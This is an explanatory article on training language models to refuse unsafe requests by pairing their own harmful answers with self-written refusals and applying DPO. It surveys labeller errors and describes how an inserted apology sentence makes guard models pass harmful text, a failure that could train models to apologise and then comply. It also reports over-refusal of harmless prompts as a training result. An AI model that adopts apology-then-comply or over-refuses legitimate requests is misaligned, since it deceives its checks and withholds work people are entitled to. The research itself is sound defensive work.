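# Training a language model to refuse unsafe requests with its own refusals and its own harmful answers

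## The training loop and the methods it combines

Safety training teaches a language model to decline requests that would cause harm if fulfilled directly, such as a request for working malware or for a letter that defrauds a pensioner. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human annotators compare pairs of answers and a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer. The language model then learns by trial and error to write answers that the second model scores highly. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026), a paper on fragile safety training, describes RLHF as resource-intensive, partly because the separate scoring model usually has to run throughout training.

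Some cheaper methods take most of their training data from the language model itself. One of them works as a loop. The language model answers unsafe prompts, and a scoring model flags the harmful answers. The language model then comments on each flagged answer and rewrites it as a refusal, and a training step makes the refusals more probable and the harmful answers less probable. Developers can repeat the loop with the newly trained model. No published paper seems to describe the whole method, but researchers have published its parts separately, and several papers since 2024 combine most of them.

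### One prompt through the loop

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) gives a mild example of an unsafe prompt: a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi network. The model being trained, known as the policy, recommends an app for doing this.

A reward model then reads the prompt and answer together and scores the answer for safety. A score below a chosen threshold gives the answer the label "harmful". A guard model, which is a classifier trained to detect unsafe prompts or answers, can replace the reward model and label the answer directly.

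Next, the policy receives its own answer with an instruction to point out what is harmful in it. The comment it writes is called the self-feedback. In the wifi example, the comment is that breaking into someone's network invades their privacy and may be illegal. The policy then receives an instruction to rewrite its answer using this feedback, and it produces a refusal that advises the user against the plan and mentions possible legal trouble. "Refusal" here means any answer that declines the harmful part of a request, with or without reasons or a safe alternative.

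Up to this point, Bai and colleagues' example runs the same way, apart from the harm label. The loop then keeps the bad answer, which they did not do. The refusal and the original answer form a preference pair for the prompt, with the refusal as the chosen answer and the recommendation of the app as the rejected one. The training step compares each answer's probability under the policy with its probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before training. It then adjusts the policy's weights to make the refusal more probable relative to the bad answer. The pair contains neither the self-feedback nor the instructions that produced it, so the policy learns to refuse when given only the request, without first producing a bad answer and feedback on it.

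### The procedure in full

```
Inputs:   policy P[0], which already follows instructions
          set X of unsafe prompts
          reward model R with safety threshold t
          feedback instruction F and rewriting instruction W
          number of refinement steps S
          number of training rounds K
          DPO setting beta
Output:   trained policy P[K]

 1  for k = 1 to K:                         (training rounds)
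 2      D = empty set of preference pairs
 3      for each prompt x in X:
 4          y = answer of P[k-1] to x
 5          if R(x, y) >= t: go to next x   (label: safe)
 6          z = y
 7          for s = 1 to S:                 (refinement steps)
 8              f = comment of P[k-1] on z, given x and F
 9              z = rewrite of z by P[k-1], given x, f and W
10          if R(x, z) >= t: add (x, chosen z, rejected y) to D
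11      P_ref = frozen copy of P[k-1]
12      P[k] = P[k-1] after DPO training on D against P_ref
13  return P[K]
```

In a hypothetical round, 10,000 unsafe prompts get one answer each, and 30% of the answers are harmful. The labeller catches 90% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones, so it flags 2,700 harmful answers and 350 safe ones. Lines 6 to 10 run on those 3,050 prompts. The other 6,950, including 300 whose harmful answers the labeller missed, contribute nothing to the round.

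Line 10 checks the rewrite the same way as the original answer, because a model that gave a harmful answer may fail to repair it. The check tests only for safety. A rewrite that changes the subject instead of refusing would pass, so a developer who wants refusals has to test for them as well.

### Refinement steps and training rounds

This literature often uses "iterative" in two senses, and the pseudocode has a separate counter for each. A refinement step (lines 7 to 9) rewrites one answer once without changing the model's weights. It requires generating two more pieces of text per flagged answer, or 6,100 in the example. A training round (lines 1 to 12) samples new answers, labels them, rewrites the bad ones and updates the weights. A developer can set the counters independently. For example, four refinement steps in a single round train the model once on refusals rewritten four times,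 while four rounds of one step each train it four times on less refined refusals.

Chen, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *IterAlign*, repeat both the revision of answers and the training. Their model revises each bad answer against a list of principles, one at a time in random order, and then trains on the results. In the next round, they look for prompts that still draw bad answers from the updated model. Nghiem, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment*, run five training rounds but write each replacement answer once.

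The main reason for a new round is that, after an update, the policy may no longer give the answers in the first batch of pairs. Making those answers even less likely would then do little to correct its remaining faults. Fresh sampling keeps the rejected answers on-policy, meaning that the current model wrote them.

### What the training step rewards

Line 12 uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023 as a way to learn from preference pairs without reinforcement learning. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

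$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer (the refusal) and $y_r$ the rejected answer (the harmful one).
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with its current weights $\theta$, gives to the whole answer $y$ after the prompt $x$.
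- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, whose weights never move during the round.
- $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets how strongly a given change in probability counts.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs in the training set.

Each fraction measures how much an answer's probability has changed since the round began. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* treats $\beta$ times the logarithm of that fraction as the model's implicit reward for the answer. Under this interpretation, the loss decreases as the refusal's reward rises relative to the harmful answer's reward.

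Before the first update, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both fractions equal 1, their logarithms are 0, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5, and the loss is 0.693. If training then makes the refusal four times as probable and the harmful answer a quarter as probable, with $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, the expression inside $\sigma$ is 0.1 × (1.386 + 1.386) = 0.277, and the loss falls only to 0.564. A small $\beta$ therefore lets the policy move far from the reference model before the pair stops having much effect on training.

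The formula rewards a wider gap between the refusal and the harmful answer, whether the refusal becomes more probable or the harmful answer less so. The gap can also widen without any visible effect. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, describes a DPO run on self-written refusals that reached near-perfect training accuracy but did not change the model's output at all. The formula also has no term for safety. It trains the policy towards whichever answer is marked as chosen, so each of the 350 false flags in the example can produce a pair that pushes the policy away from an acceptable answer.

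### Where the parts come from

Critique and revision come from Constitutional AI. Bai and colleagues started with a model that RLHF had made helpful but not harmless, and gave it prompts that crowdworkers had written to elicit harmful output. The model criticised and revised each answer several times, each time using a principle drawn at random from a list of roughly ten written principles. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the final revisions with ordinary supervised learning. This method only raises the probability of the text it trains on, so they left out the original harmful answers.

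Only their second stage compared answers. The fine-tuned model answered each harmful prompt twice, and a model picked the better answer according to a principle. Those picks trained a preference model, which guided reinforcement learning. Both answers were newly sampled, so this stage did not compare a revision with the answer it corrected.

Self-Refine (Madaan et al., 2023) uses the same cycle of answer, critique and rewrite but does not train the model, so every new prompt has to go through the cycle. It aimed to improve the quality of outputs in general. *Distilled Self-Critique of LLMs with Synthetic Data* (2023) added an external reward and a training step. For the safety task, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo judged harmlessness and gave a reward of 0 or 1.

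A small experiment by Gallego (2024), in *Merging Improves Self-Critique Against Jailbreak Attacks*, shows how much the training step adds. He used jailbreaks, prompt wordings designed to get round a model's safety training, and measured the attack success rate, the share of test prompts that drew an answer judged harmful. For the open model Mistral-7B, the rate was 91% without any defence. Critique and revision at answering time, as in Self-Refine, lowered it to 79%. DPO on pairs of revised and original answers, from only 468 training prompts, lowered it to 2%, and to 6% on jailbreak wordings not used in training.

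The size of that drop is surprising, because if revision fixed so few answers at test time, many of the "chosen" answers in training were presumably harmful too. Perhaps it is enough for the chosen answer to be consistently the safer of two bad ones, since the loss depends only on the gap between them. The trained models could also have learned to refuse everything, which would have scored just as well, and the main results include no test on harmless prompts to rule this out.

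Repeated rounds come from a different line of work. The original DPO trains once on a fixed set of pairs. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes iterative DPO as the variant in which the current policy generates candidate answers, a labeler marks them as preferred or dispreferred, and training follows. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, by Yuan and colleagues (2024), the policy labels its own answers. One model writes several answers to a prompt and grades them when prompted to. DPO on the resulting pairs changes the model's weights, which can improve its grading as well as its answers. A follow-up called Meta-Rewarding trains the judging ability explicitly, on the grounds that a judge that doesn't improve eventually gives feedback the policy can exploit.

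In iterative DPO of this kind, both answers in a pair are ordinary samples, so if a model complies with a given prompt every time, sampling can't supply a refusal to use as the chosen answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) met a version of this problem in *Don't Command, Cultivate*. They drew 16 answers per prompt from a fine-tuned eight-billion-parameter Llama model, sorted them by response type and paired a suitable answer with an unsuitable one. A significant portion of the prompts gave no pair even after 16 attempts, and the final training set had 738 pairs. Self-feedback avoids this problem by constructing the missing answer.

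### How close published work comes to the whole loop

The loop differs from Constitutional AI mainly in using the discarded answer. Gallego (2024) tested this directly in *Refined Direct Preference Optimization with Synthetic Data for Behavioral Alignment of LLMs*. He had a larger model, Mixtral, answer harmful prompts, criticise its answers and revise them. He then trained two smaller models on the results in several ways, using the same number of prompts and responses each time. GPT-3.5-turbo classed 4% of OpenHermes's test answers as safe before this training, 46% after supervised training on the revisions alone, and 94% after DPO on the revisions paired with the original answers. For Zephyr, the shares were 3%, 40% and 86%.

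About 18% of the revisions failed the safety check. Gallego kept those pairs and changed the loss so that each pair counted according to the judge's scores, which raised the results to 0.98 and 0.96. That gain is less trustworthy than the gap between supervised training and DPO, because the same judge supplied both the training signal and the test score. The experiment also differs from the loop because the students learned only once, and from another model's mistakes.

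The table sets out which parts each study contains.

| Work | What flags harmful answers | Where the replacement comes from | What the training uses | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, supervised stage | Nothing; the model revises every answer | Self-critique and revision | Revisions only | 1 |
| Gallego, jailbreak study | Nothing during training | Self-critique and revision | Pairs, DPO | 1 |
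| Gallego, refined DPO | GPT-3.5-turbo | A teacher model's critique and revision | Pairs, modified DPO on a student | 1 |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo | Self-revision under principles that GPT-4 wrote | Revisions only | Several |
| Wang and colleagues | Sorting of samples by response type | Another sample | Pairs, DPO | 1 |
| Nghiem and colleagues | The policy itself, or a small Llama judge | The untrained base model, on instruction | Single answers, then pairs | 5 |

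Nghiem and colleagues come nearest. They trained four open models of three to eight billion parameters on CARES, a set of over 18,000 synthetic medical prompts that range from harmless to highly harmful. In each round the policy answers every training prompt once, and a judge classes the answer as direct, cautious or a refusal. An answer of the wrong class for its prompt becomes the rejected half of a pair. The base model then writes the chosen half, under an instruction that specifies the class it should belong to, and the judge throws out replacements that miss. (When the policy's answer is already right, the base model writes a bad one to go with it, so correct answers produce pairs as well.)

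Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) comes before DPO and learns from single answers marked good or bad, so it needs no pairs. DPO then trains the KTO-trained model further, and whichever of the two models does better on held-out prompts goes on to the next round.

After one round, with each model judging its own answers, the safety score of the DPO version of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.63 to 0.71 on a scale of 0 to 1. The score of Meditron-8B, a medical model, rose from 0.57 to 0.81, but the share of harmless prompts that it refused or answered with undue caution also rose, from 17% to 79%. This is an extreme case of over-refusal, which *Suan* (2026) reports as a frequent result of direct preference methods. Over five rounds, the safety scores rose and then levelled off. These results are stronger evidence for the loop of labelling, replacement and retraining than for DPO on refusal pairs,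 because KTO did better in most rounds and every DPO run started from KTO's output.

Large developers use some of the same methods. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a pipeline in which a safety classifier selects harmful outputs as the rejected answers in preference pairs, though these pairs train a reward model and not the policy directly. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a system prompt to make the video platform Bilibili's 1.9-billion-parameter chat model write refusals, then trained it by DPO to prefer them to its ordinary answers.

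Li and colleagues tell the model what kind of answer to write without first asking it to comment on its bad answer, and so do Nghiem and colleagues. Written self-feedback is therefore the part of the loop whose value is least settled. Bai and colleagues found that revisions were less harmful when a critique came before them, but they measured this on the revisions themselves, and a refusal written without a critique may train the policy just as well.

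## Choosing unsafe prompts and labelling the model's answers

The training loop can use a harmful answer only if the policy gives it and the labeller identifies it. The prompts therefore have to elicit enough harmful answers, and the labeller has to identify them without flagging too many acceptable ones.

### Where unsafe prompts come from

Developers can start from public collections of unsafe prompts. For *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) took prompts from records of red teaming, in which people try to provoke a chatbot into harmful replies. They kept the opening question of each conversation and added context where a question was too short to make sense alone. The larger of their two releases has 16,851 prompts, with answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model with weak safety training. Crowdworkers checked each question-answer pair against 14 categories of harm, such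 as privacy violation and self-harm. A pair counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any category, and 55% were labelled unsafe.

The loop needs only the prompts from such a collection, because the policy generates its own answers. The labelled answers are useful for training a labeller. The crowdworkers judged each question and answer together, which matters here because every prompt in the loop is unsafe, and a labeller that relied on the prompt alone would flag even the refusals.

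BeaverTails prompts average about 14 words, and the dataset has few examples of some kinds of harm, such as child abuse. Among later collections, HarmBench has direct harmful requests for testing, WildGuardMix has adversarially framed requests, and XSTest and OR-Bench include harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones.

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, expanded 2,500 English requests from WildGuardMix into about 1.8 million harmful and harmless prompts in 44 languages. A model first replaces the words that make a request harmful with typed blanks, such as one for an illicit substance. It then translates the remaining template, which avoids the refusals that a harmful request would often trigger. It fills the blanks in the new language, sometimes with local groups or institutions, and a second model checks the result. Filling the same blanks with harmless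 words gives a matching harmless prompt.

These prompts are less varied than their number suggests, since they all derive from 2,500 seeds. For this reason, the researchers put all prompts from the same seed in either the training data or the test data. Translation can still expose faults that English prompts miss. The open model Olmo-3.1-32B gave no harmful answers to 200 English HarmBench requests, so a developer using only those requests would have found no harmful answers to train on. It gave harmful answers to 13.7% of the translated versions.

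### How many answers to sample per prompt

Suppose each answer to a prompt is harmful with probability $h$, independently of the other answers. One answer is then safe with probability $1-h$, and all of $K$ answers are safe with probability $(1-h)^K$. The chance that the prompt gives at least one harmful answer is what remains:

$$P(\text{at least one harmful answer}) = 1-(1-h)^K$$

At the start of the running example, $h$ is 30%, so one answer per prompt already gives 3,000 harmful answers. For a better-trained model with $h$ = 3%, the same 10,000 prompts give far fewer:

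| Answers per prompt ($K$) | Chance of at least one harmful answer | Prompts with a harmful answer | Answers to generate and label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 300 | 10,000 |
| 8 | 21.6% | 2,163 | 80,000 |
| 32 | 62.3% | 6,227 | 320,000 |

These figures are optimistic, because real prompts differ in how often they lead to a harmful answer. Suppose that a tenth of the prompts lead to one 30% of the time and the rest never do. The average is still 3%, but sampling eight answers per prompt produces a harmful answer for only 9.4% of prompts, and sampling more cannot raise this above 10%.

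Neuwinger and colleagues put 200 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, trying up to ten jailbreak wordings for each. The first wording succeeded on 20% of the requests. If later attempts had succeeded independently at the same rate, ten attempts would have succeeded on 89% of the requests, but the actual figure was 60%. Once the model has given harmful answers to the easy prompts, new prompts are probably a better use of computing time than more samples.

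The same researchers ran into the shortage when they built preference pairs. They first fine-tuned Apertus-8B, an open Swiss model, on a mix that included refusals of harmful prompts. They then sampled three answers to each harmful prompt, and a second model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled them. A prompt produced a pair only if its three answers included both a refusal and an unsafe answer. Most prompts produced none because the fine-tuned model, which had just learned to refuse these prompts, never complied with them. The final set had 5,088 harmful-prompt pairs. The safety data contained about 208,000 rows with harmful prompts, so if the sampling covered all of them, roughly one row in forty produced a pair.

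Jailbreak wordings drew harmful answers from Apertus-8B 31.8% of the time before the fine-tuning but only 0.9% afterwards, a lower rate than for ordinary harmful requests, so they did not remain a useful source of harmful answers. The researchers chose not to use harmful answers from a weaker model, which kept the pairs on-policy.

Self-feedback has a small advantage here, since it needs only the harmful answer. Sampling both a refusal and a harmful answer succeeds with probability $1-(1-h)^K-h^K$, since a prompt also fails if every answer is harmful. For a model that complies 90% of the time, three samples almost always include a harmful answer but include both kinds only 27% of the time. Self-feedback doesn't help with prompts that draw no harmful answers.

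### Pairs from harmless prompts

The other 53,184 pairs in the multilingual study came from harmless prompts, with a helpful answer as the chosen one and a refusal as the rejected one. The policy's ordinary answers to these prompts often included no refusal, so Neuwinger and colleagues also instructed it to refuse each prompt and used that refusal when there was no other. They added short everyday requests to the harmless prompts because almost all the short requests in their safety data were otherwise paired with refusals.

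With about ten harmless-prompt pairs for each harmful one, DPO made Apertus-8B less likely both to answer harmful prompts and to refuse harmless ones. Supervised fine-tuning cut the attack success rate on the multilingual HarmBench prompts from 10.3% to 3.0%, and DPO cut it further to 1.4%. Fine-tuning raised the refusal rate on matching harmless prompts from 10.3% to 13.4%, but DPO lowered it to 6.3%. Olmo-3-7B did less well, with its refusals of harmless prompts rising from 2.7% to 28.4% after fine-tuning and falling only to 19.8% after DPO. Both models also got worse at mathematics. Apertus-8B's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, fell from 63.3% to 51.4% over the two steps.

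The study did not test the two kinds of pair separately, so it can't show how much the 5,088 harmful-prompt pairs contributed. Some of the harmless labels are also doubtful. In a small check, safety experts agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones. Some pairs may therefore have trained the model to answer requests that the experts would have wanted it to refuse.

### What can serve as the labeller

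The pseudocode's reward model $R$ has to measure harm, which a general reward model may not do. Developers usually train such a model on comparisons, with the loss $-\log\sigma(R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_2))$, where people preferred answer $y_1$ to $y_2$. If they preferred the more helpful answer, a detailed recipe for methamphetamine can score high and a refusal low. A threshold on this score would then flag the refusal as harmful and pass the recipe. Ji and colleagues had crowdworkers rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and found that the scores of a reward model trained on helpfulness had no significant correlation with the safety label.

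A comparison loss also doesn't determine which score separates safe answers from harmful ones. It depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves the loss unchanged.

Ji and colleagues solved both problems with a cost model, which gives higher scores to more harmful answers. Its loss has two terms:

$$L_C = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_1)-C(x,y_2)\big)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(s(x,y)\,C(x,y)\big)\right]$$

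Here $y_1$ is the more harmful of two answers, and $s$ is +1 for an answer labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term trains the model to give the more harmful answer a higher score. The second pushes the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it, so zero becomes the threshold. To use this model in the pseudocode, a developer would set $R=-C$ and $t=0$.

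On held-out answers, the sign of the cost matched the safety label 95.62% of the time. Crowdworkers agreed with each other on the safety label less often, in 81.68% of cases in the larger release. The test set closely resembled the training data, with answers from the same Alpaca-7B, which may have raised the model's accuracy. Its accuracy could be lower on another policy's answers.

A guard model's verdicts depend on the harm categories in its training data. A prompted judge is a general language model with written instructions for deciding what counts as harmful. It is easier to adapt to a particular content policy, but its verdicts depend on how the instructions are worded. The model being trained can also judge its own answers, as it did in part of the healthcare study by Nghiem and colleagues. This needs no second model, but a model that fails to recognise a request as harmful may comply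 and then label its own answer safe.

Whichever labeller a developer chooses, they can check how well a threshold works by having people label a sample of the policy's own answers. The sample needs enough harmful answers to give a useful estimate of the share the labeller catches. If it has 100 harmful answers and the labeller catches 90, the estimated catch rate of 90% has a standard error of 3 percentage points.

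### Errors in the first round

In the running example, the first round's 10,000 answers divide like this:

| Answer | Label | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmful | 2,700 | The intended pair: a refusal preferred to a harmful answer |
| Harmful | Safe | 300 | No pair |
| Safe | Harmful | 350 | A rewrite preferred to an acceptable answer |
| Safe | Safe | 6,650 | No pair |

Of the 3,050 answers flagged as unsafe, 11.5% are actually safe. If the policy had already refused, a false flag produces a pair of refusals, which mostly trains the policy to prefer one wording. A false flag does more damage if the answer was safe and useful. For example, one BeaverTails prompt asks how to "get rid of" homeless people, and Alpaca-7B replied with suggestions about affordable housing and mental health care. Falsely flagging that reply could produce a pair in which a refusal is preferred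 to a sensible answer, which encourages over-refusal.

Labellers tend to miss particular kinds of harm, so the policy gets little training on those kinds. The 300 misses would be a minor loss if they were a random sample.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If a stricter threshold caught 95% of the harmful answers but also flagged 10% of the safe ones, the round would gain up to 150 good pairs and up to 350 bad ones. Safe answers outnumber harmful ones even in this first round, so a rise in the false-flag rate adds more bad pairs than an equal rise in the catch rate adds good ones.

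The labeller also checks the rewrites, where an error can be worse because a harmful rewrite that passes becomes the chosen answer in its pair. In Gallego's refined-DPO experiment, about 18% of revisions failed the safety check. At that rate, about 486 of 2,700 rewrites would still be harmful, and a labeller that misses 10% of harmful answers would let about 49 of them into the training set.

### How often real labellers are wrong

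Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied eight automatic evaluators to the same answers. They ran an automated jailbreak attack on two Llama chat models, using the 520 harmful requests in a collection called AdvBench. One author then labelled all 1,040 answers under written criteria and judged 48 of them harmful. The paper gives the errors of four evaluators in full:

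| Evaluator | Harmful answers caught, of 48 | Other answers flagged, of 992 | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 41 | 27 | 60% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 | 20 | 69% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 | 82% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 | 45 | 22% |

Fourteen of the HarmBench classifier's 21 misses were answers by Llama-3 to requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation. It also scored each answer without the request, so it flagged refusals for mentioning bombs or weapons. In the loop, these false flags would lead to needless rewriting of answers that were already refusals.

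Of the evaluators, GPT-4o with written criteria and a yes-or-no question agreed most closely with the human labels. Its Cohen's kappa was 0.81 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Another GPT-4o prompt asked for a rating from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 and above as harmful gave a kappa of 0.65, and counting only 5s lowered it to 0.31. The threshold mattered little for a judge with a 0–10 scale, because most of its scores were near 0 or 10.

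These results depend on one annotator and only 48 harmful answers, and they don't transfer well between test sets. Llama Guard 3 caught 94% of the harmful answers here, but *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the eight-billion-parameter version caught only 62% of those in WildGuardTest, the test portion of WildGuardMix. The nine guard models in that study caught between 62% and 81%, so the running example's 90% may be too high.

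Judges disagree partly about where harm begins. Neuwinger and colleagues had other models rejudge a sample of 5,000 answers. The second judge agreed closely with the original one on whether an answer refused a harmless request (kappa 0.90). The two replacement judges for harmfulness agreed with the original much less (kappa 0.40 and 0.46), mainly because it also counted partial compliance and information with both harmful and legitimate uses as harmful. The direction of the study's main results did not change, but using a different judge in the loop would select different answers for training.

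### Guard models and refusal wording

Feng and colleagues found that inserting a refusal sentence into a harmful answer can make a guard model label it harmless, which is a particular problem for this loop. They took the 282 harmful answers in WildGuardTest, inserted a sentence such as "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request", and left the harmful text unchanged. They then counted the answers whose label changed from harmful to harmless.

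At least one of three refusal sentences changed WildGuard-7B's verdict on 37.7% of the harmful answers when placed at the start. Three control sentences, including one about the capital of France, changed only 0.7% of the verdicts. The effect grew as the refusal became more complete, from 4.6% for "I cannot" alone to 37.7% for the full apology. It also occurred when the sentence came in the middle or at the end. Smaller guard models were generally more vulnerable than larger ones from the same family.

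The likely cause is the training data. WildGuardMix has 10,651 refusals among its answers to harmful prompts, all labelled "unharmful". A guard model can therefore do well in training by treating refusal wording as proof of safety. Two guards trained on data from Aegis2, a set with more varied safe answers, were much less vulnerable. The refusal sentences changed 5.6% and 4.9% of their verdicts, close to the control rates of 5.3% and 3.6%. The guards also differ in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the training data.

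This weakness could do the most damage when WildGuard-7B labels rewrites. A policy that has just been told to refuse might add an apology but leave the harmful content in place, and if WildGuard-7B missed the harm, training would reward apologising before complying. In the earlier calculation, 486 rewrites were still harmful. WildGuard-7B would miss about 160 of these at its ordinary miss rate, and about 340 if they all began with the full apology.

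The researchers also tested a repair that switches off a small set of the guard model's internal components and leaves its other weights unchanged. They identified the components behind the error using 300 examples in which a refusal sentence had changed the verdict. Across seven guard models, the repair reduced the average share of verdicts changed by a sentence at the start from 16.4% to 3.4%. On unmodified answers, the average F1 score, which reflects both missed harmful answers and false flags, barely changed, going from 75.3% to 75.0%.

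### An audit of preference labels

A single verdict does not show where a labeller went wrong, so Lyu and Rahmani (2026) split the judgment into smaller parts in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*. Llama-3.3-70B recorded the topic of each prompt and nine yes-or-no facts about the prompt and the answer, such as whether the user wanted step-by-step instructions. Eight fixed rules turned these facts into a verdict on each answer, and the answer with the better verdict was chosen. Anyone can recompute a label from the stored facts, but the facts may be wrong.

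The researchers checked the facts that the model reported about 200 prompts against the majority view of six human raters. In 43 cases, the model reported a request for step-by-step instructions where the raters saw none, but it never missed one that they saw. Under the rules, this error can turn an acceptable answer on a sensitive topic into "harmful compliance" and make a refusal of the same prompt look justified. The model gave no usable output for eight prompts, all among the 22 harmful ones about self-harm, because it refused or offered support instead of filling in the form. A labelling model's safety training can therefore leave gaps in the labels for harmful prompts.

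In only 90 of the final 465 pairs, a justified refusal was labelled as better than harmful compliance. In 373, a helpful answer was labelled as better than an unjustified refusal. After DPO on these pairs, Gemma-4-12B refused 85.0% of 655 toxic prompts. It also refused 40.8% of 1,319 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, averaged over five training runs. Without the model's refusal rates before training, we can't tell how training on the pairs changed them.

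A second experiment gives a better idea of how much the labels matter. The researchers asked the same Llama model to judge the answers directly, and it reversed the rule-based labels on 93 of 443 pairs (21%). Gemma refused 45.6% of harmless prompts when trained on the judge's labels, compared with 40.5% when trained on the rule-based labels for the same pairs. Refusals of toxic prompts differed by only 0.2 percentage points, within the variation between runs. In this experiment, the choice of labels affected over-refusal more than refusal of toxic prompts, but the result comes from one small set of pairs selected by the rule-based method, and the researchers measured refusals with a simple search for refusal wording.

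## Getting the model to write the refusals

After the labeller flags an answer, the policy has to write a refusal to replace it. The developer has to write the instructions for this, check the result and decide which texts to keep.

### From flagged answer to stored refusal

The policy first receives the request and its own flagged answer, and has to name what is harmful in the answer. It then receives both texts again, together with its comment, and has to rewrite the answer. The prompts can be short:

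```
FEEDBACK
Read this request and the answer to it. Is any part of the answer dangerous,
illegal, abusive or an invasion of privacy? If so, name that part and explain
the harm. If not, write "no harm found".
Request: {request}
Answer: {flagged answer}

REWRITE
Rewrite the answer, using the comment. If the request itself is harmful,
decline politely, give a reason, and offer a safe alternative if there is one.
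Remove harmful details; a warning beside them is not enough.
Output only the new answer.
Request: {request}
Answer: {flagged answer}
Comment: {comment}

CHECK (for a separate judge)
1. Does the new answer decline the harmful part of the request?
2. Would any part of it still help someone carry out the request?
3. Does it mention an earlier answer, a comment or a rewriting task?
Request: {request}
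New answer: {rewrite}
```

Chacón Menke and Phan (2025) used similar prompts for feedback and rewriting in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* They found that the feedback prompt should list the kinds of harm to look for and recommend refusal only "if necessary". This kept the models from changing answers that were already harmless.

A mild case might go like this:

| Text | Wording | Use |
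|---|---|---|
| Request | How can I read my flatmate's messages without her noticing? | Stored as the prompt |
| Flagged answer | Borrow her phone while it is unlocked and install an app that forwards her messages to you. | Stored as the rejected answer |
| Self-feedback | The answer explains how to spy on someone through her own phone. That invades her privacy and may be illegal. | Deleted |
| Rewrite | I can't help you read her messages in secret, because that would invade her privacy and may be illegal. If something she has done worries you, I can help you plan how to raise it with her. | Stored as the chosen answer |

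A worse rewrite would warn the user that secret monitoring may be illegal and then repeat the advice about the app. The warning sounds responsible, but the rewrite would help a snooping flatmate as much as the original. The second question in the check is meant to catch such rewrites. Feng and colleagues found that refusal wording can make a guard model miss the harmful text next to it, so a guard model may not catch them.

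The third question is whether the text contains traces of the rewriting task. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, asked a model to reword existing refusals and sometimes got remarks about the task instead. They removed these with a keyword filter, because a model trained on them might learn to comment on its instructions instead of answering. They also rejected any text that ran past 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) without finishing.

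When a rewording failed, Xie and colleagues could use the original refusal instead. In the loop, the only fallback is the harmful answer, so the developer has to try again or drop the prompt. Dropping it is simpler, but the policy probably most needs training on the prompts that fail.

If the rewrite passes, the developer stores it without the comment and the rewriting instruction. The model sampled the rewrite $z$ from $\pi(z \mid x, y, f, W)$, where $x$ is the request, $y$ the flagged answer, $f$ the comment and $W$ the rewriting instruction. DPO, however, adjusts $\pi(z \mid x)$, the probability of $z$ given only the request. The refusal is only approximately on-policy, because the model might rarely have written it without the extra context.

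### Other ways to get a refusal

A developer can skip the feedback and tell the model to refuse. *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) puts an instruction before each harmful prompt, stating that the prompt is harmful and that the model should refuse it. The method doesn't show the model a bad answer. Llama Guard 3 filters out any output it classifies as unsafe, and the remaining refusals go into the training set without the instruction.

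Few outputs failed this test. Llama Guard 3 discarded 4.84% of the answers to harmful prompts from Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in its family, and 0.16% of those from Qwen3-8B. The highest discard rate was 12.86%, for a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. In Gallego's refined-DPO experiment, about 18% of the revisions written after a critique failed the safety check. The two experiments used different models and judges, and Llama Guard may have passed some harmful text because it contained refusal wording, so the real difference could be smaller.

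A direct instruction to refuse has a disadvantage when the label is wrong. If the labeller flags a sensible answer, the policy will usually refuse as told, and the refusal will pass the check and become the chosen answer.

A hint, such as a note that the request may be harmful, leaves the policy more freedom. The policy can still give a useful answer to the safe part of a request, but it can also ignore the hint and comply. The nearest evidence comes from SafePath, which Lee and colleagues used for comparison. SafePath trains a model to start its reasoning with "Let's think about safety first" but does not train it on anything after that sentence.

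Lee and colleagues used a safety average that combines the rates of harmful answers on three test sets with the rate of refusals on harmless prompts from XSTest, so lower is better. For Qwen3-8B, SafePath lowered this average from 19.6% to 11.5%, while training on the model's own refusals to the same prompts lowered it to 4.5%. SafePath trains the model on the hint itself, so its result is only indirect evidence about using a hint to obtain refusals.

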